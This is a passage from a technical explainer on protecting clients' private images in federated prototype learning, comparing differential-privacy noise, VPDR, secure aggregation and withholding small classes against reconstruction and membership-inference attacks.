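With a small ε, the server would have been almost as likely to receive the same upload if the client had held a different image. δ is a small allowance for this guarantee to fail, set to 10⁻⁵ in Wang's tests. If an attacker knows that a class contains either photograph A or photograph B and thinks both equally likely, the inequality at ε = 1 limits the attacker to guessing correctly about 73% of the time. Gaussian noise calibrated to that ε lowers the limit to 55%. At ε = 10, the limit with Gaussian noise is 84%.

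An attacker can't weaken the guarantee by further computation, because a generator or trained decoder has only the noisy prototype to work from. Seeing an attack fail doesn't provide the same assurance.

The guarantee applies to each example separately. If 40 scan slices come from one patient, replacing all of them can move the prototype 40 times as far as replacing one, and a budget of ε = 1 per slice no longer rules out near-certain identification of the patient. A hospital could average each patient's slices first and count patients instead of slices, but n would be smaller and the prototype would need more noise. The guarantee also treats the class label and class size as public.

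### Small classes need the most noise

With R = 10 and 512 numbers per embedding, the typical length of the noise is

σ · (2 · 10/n) · √512 ≈ 453 σ/n

For n = 5 this is about 90σ, and for n = 500 about 0.9σ. The exact calibration for Gaussian noise, which *FedDP-PALD* also uses, gives σ ≈ 3.7 for a single upload at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If the client uploads in every round, the server could average the uploads to cancel some of the noise, so σ has to grow with the square root of the number of rounds. For the 20 rounds in Wang's experiments, σ is about 17.

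| Class size | Length of the noise, as a multiple of σ | One upload, ε = 1 | 20 uploads, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 338 | 1,510 |
| 20 | 23 | 84 | 377 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 17 | 75 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 15 |

Clipping limits each embedding's norm to R = 10, so even a prototype averaged over 500 images contains more noise than signal when the privacy accounting covers 20 rounds. Changing R doesn't alter this ratio, because the noise is also proportional to R.

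The noise damages training less than its total length suggests, though, because it spreads over 512 perpendicular directions and is only about a twenty-third as long along any one of them. The difference between a dog prototype and a cat prototype lies along one direction. At a class size of 100 and 20 uploads, the noise along that direction is about 3.3, so the server can still tell some classes apart.

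Stopping reconstruction takes much less noise than stopping membership inference, because an attacker needs many of the 512 numbers to be roughly right to reconstruct an image. For a class with one image, a single upload at ε = 10, which most privacy researchers would call weak, carries noise with a length of about 226. That is 23 times the limit on the embedding's length, so an image that matched the upload would match almost nothing but noise. At the same ε, an attacker who only has to decide which of two known photographs was used can still be right up to 84% of the time.

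### Attacks on noisy prototypes

Wang and colleagues repeated their inversion and membership attacks on FedProto with standard noise. The hit rate is the share of synthetic images whose embedding is closest to the correct class's prototype.

| | Office-Caltech | PACS | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, no noise | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Cosine similarity, ε = 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
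| Cosine similarity, ε = 1 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Hit rate, ε = 2 | 33% | 66% | 97% |
| Hit rate, ε = 1 | 20% | 54% | 83% |
| Membership AUC, ε = 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The differences between the collections follow class size. Each prototype averages roughly 20 images on Office-Caltech and 100 on PACS. Digits is much larger, and the client that holds MNIST would have about 600 images of each digit if it drew its 10% share from the usual training set. Larger classes need less noise for the same ε, so their prototypes are less distorted. The high hit rate on Digits therefore doesn't mean the guarantee is weaker there.

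Since the attacker already has the label, the hit rate is a better measure of usefulness than of privacy. On Office-Caltech at ε = 1, only a fifth of the reconstructions were nearest to the right class, compared with the tenth expected from guessing among ten classes. Prototypes that degraded are also of little use to the server.

The cosine similarity is also ambiguous, because Wang and colleagues measure it against "the target prototype" without specifying whether that is the noisy upload or the clean average. If it is the noisy upload, a similarity of 0.64 mainly shows that the encoder can't produce an embedding that matches an almost random vector, and gives little information about how close the attacker came to the client's data.

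Their attack is also the basic one, with a smoothness penalty as its only image prior. This matters less for the noisy prototypes than for the undefended ones, because the guarantee also limits stronger attackers. But the guarantee doesn't cover the client's adapters, which the simulated attacker also has. The client trained them on private images without adding noise.

### VPDR and the cost in accuracy

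Standard noise treats all 512 positions alike, though some distinguish the classes much better than others. VPDR, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, tries to put less noise on the useful positions. Its first part, variance-adaptive noise, works like this:

1. The client scores each position by how much the class averages differ there, divided by how much images of the same class differ.
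2. It caps the scores at 0.1, adds random noise to them, and picks the 103 positions (a fifth of the total) with the highest results. This costs a tenth of the privacy budget, because the choice itself depends on private data.
3. It clips the chosen positions and the rest separately, averages them, and gives the chosen ones less noise.

With the published settings, the chosen positions receive about 0.6 times the standard noise and the others about 1.7 times. The noise vector as a whole is more than 1.5 times as long as the standard one, so the method can help only if it picks good positions.

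Taken literally, the published settings make the pick close to random. The score is what statisticians call an F ratio, which averages about 1 even for a position that carries no class information, so a cap of 0.1 makes nearly all scores equal. The noise on the scores then has a scale of

2 · 103 · 0.1 · 20 / 0.1 = 4,120

Multiplying twice the number of chosen positions by the cap and the number of rounds, then dividing by the budget for this step, gives about 41,000 times the cap. Either the code uses other values, or the gains in accuracy come from something other than a good choice of positions.

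The second part, soft clipping, deals with the choice of R. Ordinary clipping leaves short embeddings short, although the noise is scaled for embeddings of length R. VPDR therefore adds a layer during local training that rescales every embedding z to

R · z / (‖z‖ + 0.05 R)

With R = 10, an embedding of length 2 grows to 8 and one of length 40 shrinks to 9.9. Both are then close to the limit of 10, so the same noise does less harm. A classifier could undo this rescaling during training by enlarging its weights. To prevent this, the client keeps a slowly updated copy of the classifier, applies it to the unclipped embeddings, and trains the current classifier to give the same predictions on the clipped ones. All of this stays on the client and uses none of the privacy budget.

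The table gives average accuracy at ε = 1 for three of the six methods tested. FedPCL, which is related to FedProto, pulls embeddings towards the prototype of their own class and away from the prototypes of other classes.

| Method | Noise | Office-Caltech | PACS | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedProto | Standard | 90.8% | 90.6% | 94.4% |
| FedProto | VPDR | 93.4% | 92.7% | 96.1% |
| FedPCL | Standard | 86.8% | 79.7% | 93.8% |
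| FedPCL | VPDR | 90.2% | 86.9% | 95.4% |
| MPFT | Standard | 92.2% | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| MPFT | VPDR | 94.7% | 94.9% | 96.6% |

VPDR gave higher accuracy than standard noise in every comparison, and the attacks did about as well against both. Each of VPDR's two parts alone raised FedProto's accuracy on Office-Caltech by about two points, and both together raised it by 2.5, so their benefits mostly overlap. VPDR added about 8% to computing time.

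The tables have no row without noise, so the accuracy lost to the noise can't be worked out from these figures. They also lack a row for clients that train alone, which may be the more important omission. Each client starts from a pretrained network, trains its own adapters, and is tested only on its own kind of images, so it can do well without the federation. In the MPFT experiments of Zhang and colleagues, clients that trained alone scored 86.1% on their own kind of DomainNet images, higher than with any federated method. FedProto's 90.8% on Office-Caltech, with prototypes that were nearly all noise, may therefore be due more to local training than to the prototypes.

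Halving the privacy budget to ε = 0.5 lowered the accuracy of FedProto with standard noise by 0.2 to 1.2 points, which fits this reading. FedPCL, which depends more on the prototypes, lost 9.7 points on Digits. The clearest hint of how much accuracy noise takes from small classes comes from CIFAR-10, divided among 20 clients. FedProto with standard noise reached 96.3% when the classes were spread almost evenly and 42.8% when they were spread very unevenly, which leaves many clients with tiny classes. But an uneven split can also reduce accuracy without noise, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

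### Noise without clipping

Many prototype methods add noise without clipping and call the result differential privacy. Zhang and colleagues add q · N(0, s²) to every number in the prototype and, citing an earlier method called DBE, consider q = 0.2 and s = 0.05 sufficient. With these settings, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per number and a total length of about 0.23 for a prototype of 512 numbers.

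How well noise of 0.23 protects the images depends on the length of the embeddings. If the client scales them to length 1, which amounts to clipping, a prototype of 100 images gets the equivalent of ε ≈ 10, and a class needs about 750 images to reach ε = 1. If the embeddings have length 10, the same noise at a class size of 100 corresponds to an ε of more than 250, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. Without any limit on the length, no finite ε exists, because a single image with a very long embedding can move the average arbitrarily far.

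The noise protects images even less when MPFT uses random sampling, which uploads the embeddings of single images. For embeddings of length 1, each noisy vector stays within about 0.23 of the original, while two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 0.63 apart. Anyone with a candidate photograph and the public encoder could still find its vector among the uploads.

The MPFT paper reports accuracy for class means on 50 DomainNet categories:

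| Standard deviation per number | Length of the noise (512 numbers) | Accuracy on other clients' kinds of images | Accuracy on the client's own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.8% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 80.6% | 78.1% |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 80.8% | 78.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 80.7% | 77.5% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 79.0% | 74.4% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that some noisy settings did better than the noise-free one. The largest gain is about a tenth of a percentage point and is probably due to chance.

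The accuracy losses are small even at 50 times the recommended noise, but they may be large relative to the gain from sharing prototypes. MPFT classifies with a fixed layer built from CLIP's text encoder, which works to some extent before any federated training. In a version of the test with 18 clients, the competing method FedProx peaked at round 0, with 76.9% accuracy on other clients' kinds of images and 71.7% on a client's own. If a model without shared prototypes would score roughly the same, sharing them adds about four points on other clients' images and six on a client's own. The strongest noise would then remove close to half of the first gain and more than half of the second.

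Other designs use even less noise. *FedDAP* (2026), which uses a separate global prototype for each domain, adds noise in the same way with q = 0.1 and s = 0.05, or 0.005 per number. *Taming Cross-Domain Representation Variance in Federated Prototype Learning with Heterogeneous Data Domains* (2024), where clients upload cluster centres, uses the same settings. There, the noise on the prototypes lowered average accuracy by at most 0.77%. This small loss isn't evidence of protection, because noise this weak would barely affect accuracy even if it protected nobody.

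### One upload of a shorter vector

*FedDP-PALD* describes a method, DP-PMA, whose release is better suited to added noise. It is meant for hospitals with chest X-rays and heart recordings. The hospitals first train an encoder together. Each hospital then clips its embeddings, splits every class into four fixed groups, averages each group, and adds noise to the four means. The server matches similar means across hospitals, merges them, and generates synthetic embeddings from the result.

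The embeddings have only 64 numbers, and each hospital releases its prototypes once. At ε = 1, a group needs about 60 images before the length of the noise vector falls to the clipping limit. If the embeddings had 512 numbers and each hospital uploaded its prototypes 20 times, a group would need about 750 images.

The groups must be fixed in advance for the guarantee to hold. Wang and colleagues also apply the sensitivity formula to cluster centres, with the cluster's size in place of n. But replacing one image can make the clustering algorithm move other images between clusters, which can shift a centre much further than the formula allows. Fixed groups avoid this problem but lose the benefit of clustering, because a group chosen without looking at the embeddings is a random sample of the class. The four means are then noisy estimates of the same centre, and a single mean over the whole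 class would have a quarter of the noise of each.

Without noise, a membership attack on the released prototypes had an AUC of 0.623. With noise, it fell to 0.509 at ε = 8 and 0.502 at ε = 1. The effect of noise on classifier performance is again hard to judge. A classifier trained on the synthetic embeddings had an AUC of 0.86 without noise and 0.91 at ε = 1, but the researchers warn against concluding that more noise helps, because each privacy budget involved a separately trained generator and only three classifier runs.

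DP-PMA protects the prototypes from the server and from anyone who sees the server's output. It does not protect the class counts or the eight rounds of encoder training before the release. A simple membership attack on the trained encoder reached an AUC of 0.585, higher than any attack on the noisy prototypes. A hospital that adopted only this defence would stop the larger of its two leaks but not the smaller one. Clients can also protect training by clipping each image's gradient and adding noise at every step. In the paper on cluster centres, this reduced accuracy by up to 2.45% at ε = 4, about three times the loss from the weak noise on the prototypes.

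### Noise aimed at the reconstruction

Xu and colleagues, who defined the Invertibility Loss, use it to find where adding noise most disrupts the attacker's reconstruction. Suppose an encoder outputs the sum of two pixels and a thousandth of their difference. Noise of 0.1 on the sum shifts the attacker's estimate of each pixel by 0.05. The same noise on the second output shifts the estimated difference by 100, because the attacker has to multiply that output by 1,000 to recover the difference. In general, noise along a direction of the embedding disturbs the reconstruction in inverse proportion to that direction's singular value.

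Xu and colleagues' method for embeddings adds noise only to a middle band of singular directions. It leaves out the strongest directions, which make up the first 60% of the singular values, because noise there reduces accuracy and barely hinders the attacker. It also leaves out the weakest, beyond 95%, which they assume no practical attacker can use. They report higher accuracy than with ordinary noise and equal or better protection against reconstruction.

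This defence protects only against image recovery. The upload is exact in the directions without noise, so no finite ε describes it, and an attacker with a candidate photograph can compare those directions. The client also uses the private image to choose the directions, and that choice may leak information. The defence is harder to apply to a prototype, because each averaged image has its own Jacobian and the average has none. The researchers tested it on gradients and the embeddings of single images, but not on class means.

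They also analyse deleting some of the numbers before the upload, which leaves an attacker fewer directions to use. This adds little protection for a prototype, because a 512-number embedding of a photograph already leaves about 150,000 directions undetermined, and deleting half of the numbers would add only 256 more.

### Hiding prototypes inside a sum

Encrypting the connection stops eavesdroppers, but the server still reads every upload. Secure aggregation also hides the individual prototypes from the server. In the standard design, which Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017, each pair of clients agrees on random numbers that mask their uploads and cancel in the total.

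Suppose hospital A has 10 images of a class with the mean (1, 1), and hospital B has 30 with the mean (2, 0). Their sums are (10, 10) and (60, 0). The hospitals agree on a random mask, (37, −52), which A adds to its sum and B subtracts from its sum. The server receives (47, −42) and (23, 52), which look random on their own, and adds them to get (70, 10). The hospitals mask their class sizes in the same way, so the server learns only the total of 40 and the global prototype, (1.75, 0.25). Masking doesn't affect accuracy, and it adds little traffic because prototypes are small.

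The global prototype remains exposed. If only one hospital has images of a class, the sum is that hospital's own contribution. If two hospitals do, each can subtract its own contribution to obtain the other's. The server can isolate one client's contribution if all the other clients help it, or if it adds fake clients. Comparing the sums from two rounds can also isolate a newly added image.

Some designs, such as MPFT, also can't sum the clients' prototypes, because the server needs them separately. FedDAP's server sends every client one global prototype per domain, so if each domain belongs to only one client, every client receives the other clients' prototypes, regardless of what the server can see.

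Secure aggregation works best when combined with noise. Suppose 20 hospitals each have five images of a rare disease, and R = 10. With ordinary local noise at ε = 1 and one upload, each prototype carries noise about 338 long, and averaging the 20 prototypes reduces it to about 75. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total over 100 images, so each hospital can add a small share of the noise required for a class of 100, and the noise in the global prototype is about 17 long. That is less than a quarter as much noise for the same guarantee. But each hospital now depends on the others to add their shares. If half of them don't, the variance of the noise is only half of what the calculation assumed.

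### Keeping back small classes

A client can also withhold any prototype that averages fewer than a minimum number of images, as Kim and colleagues suggested for ProtoFSSL. This stops the easiest form of prototype inversion, where the target is a single image's embedding. It does much less against membership inference. For a class of 100 images and an exact mean, the best test in the earlier model still has an AUC of 0.95.

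The rule itself can also leak information. If a hospital's prototype for a disease is missing in one round and appears in the next, the server learns that the hospital has just crossed the threshold. A client could avoid this by deciding once, before training, which classes it will share.

The threshold hurts rare classes. Secure aggregation would let the federation apply it to the hospitals' combined patient count instead of to each hospital's. Twenty hospitals with five patients each would pass a threshold of 50 together, though none would alone. They would need a way to check the total before anyone sees the prototype, and a way to stop the server from reducing the group to a single hospital.
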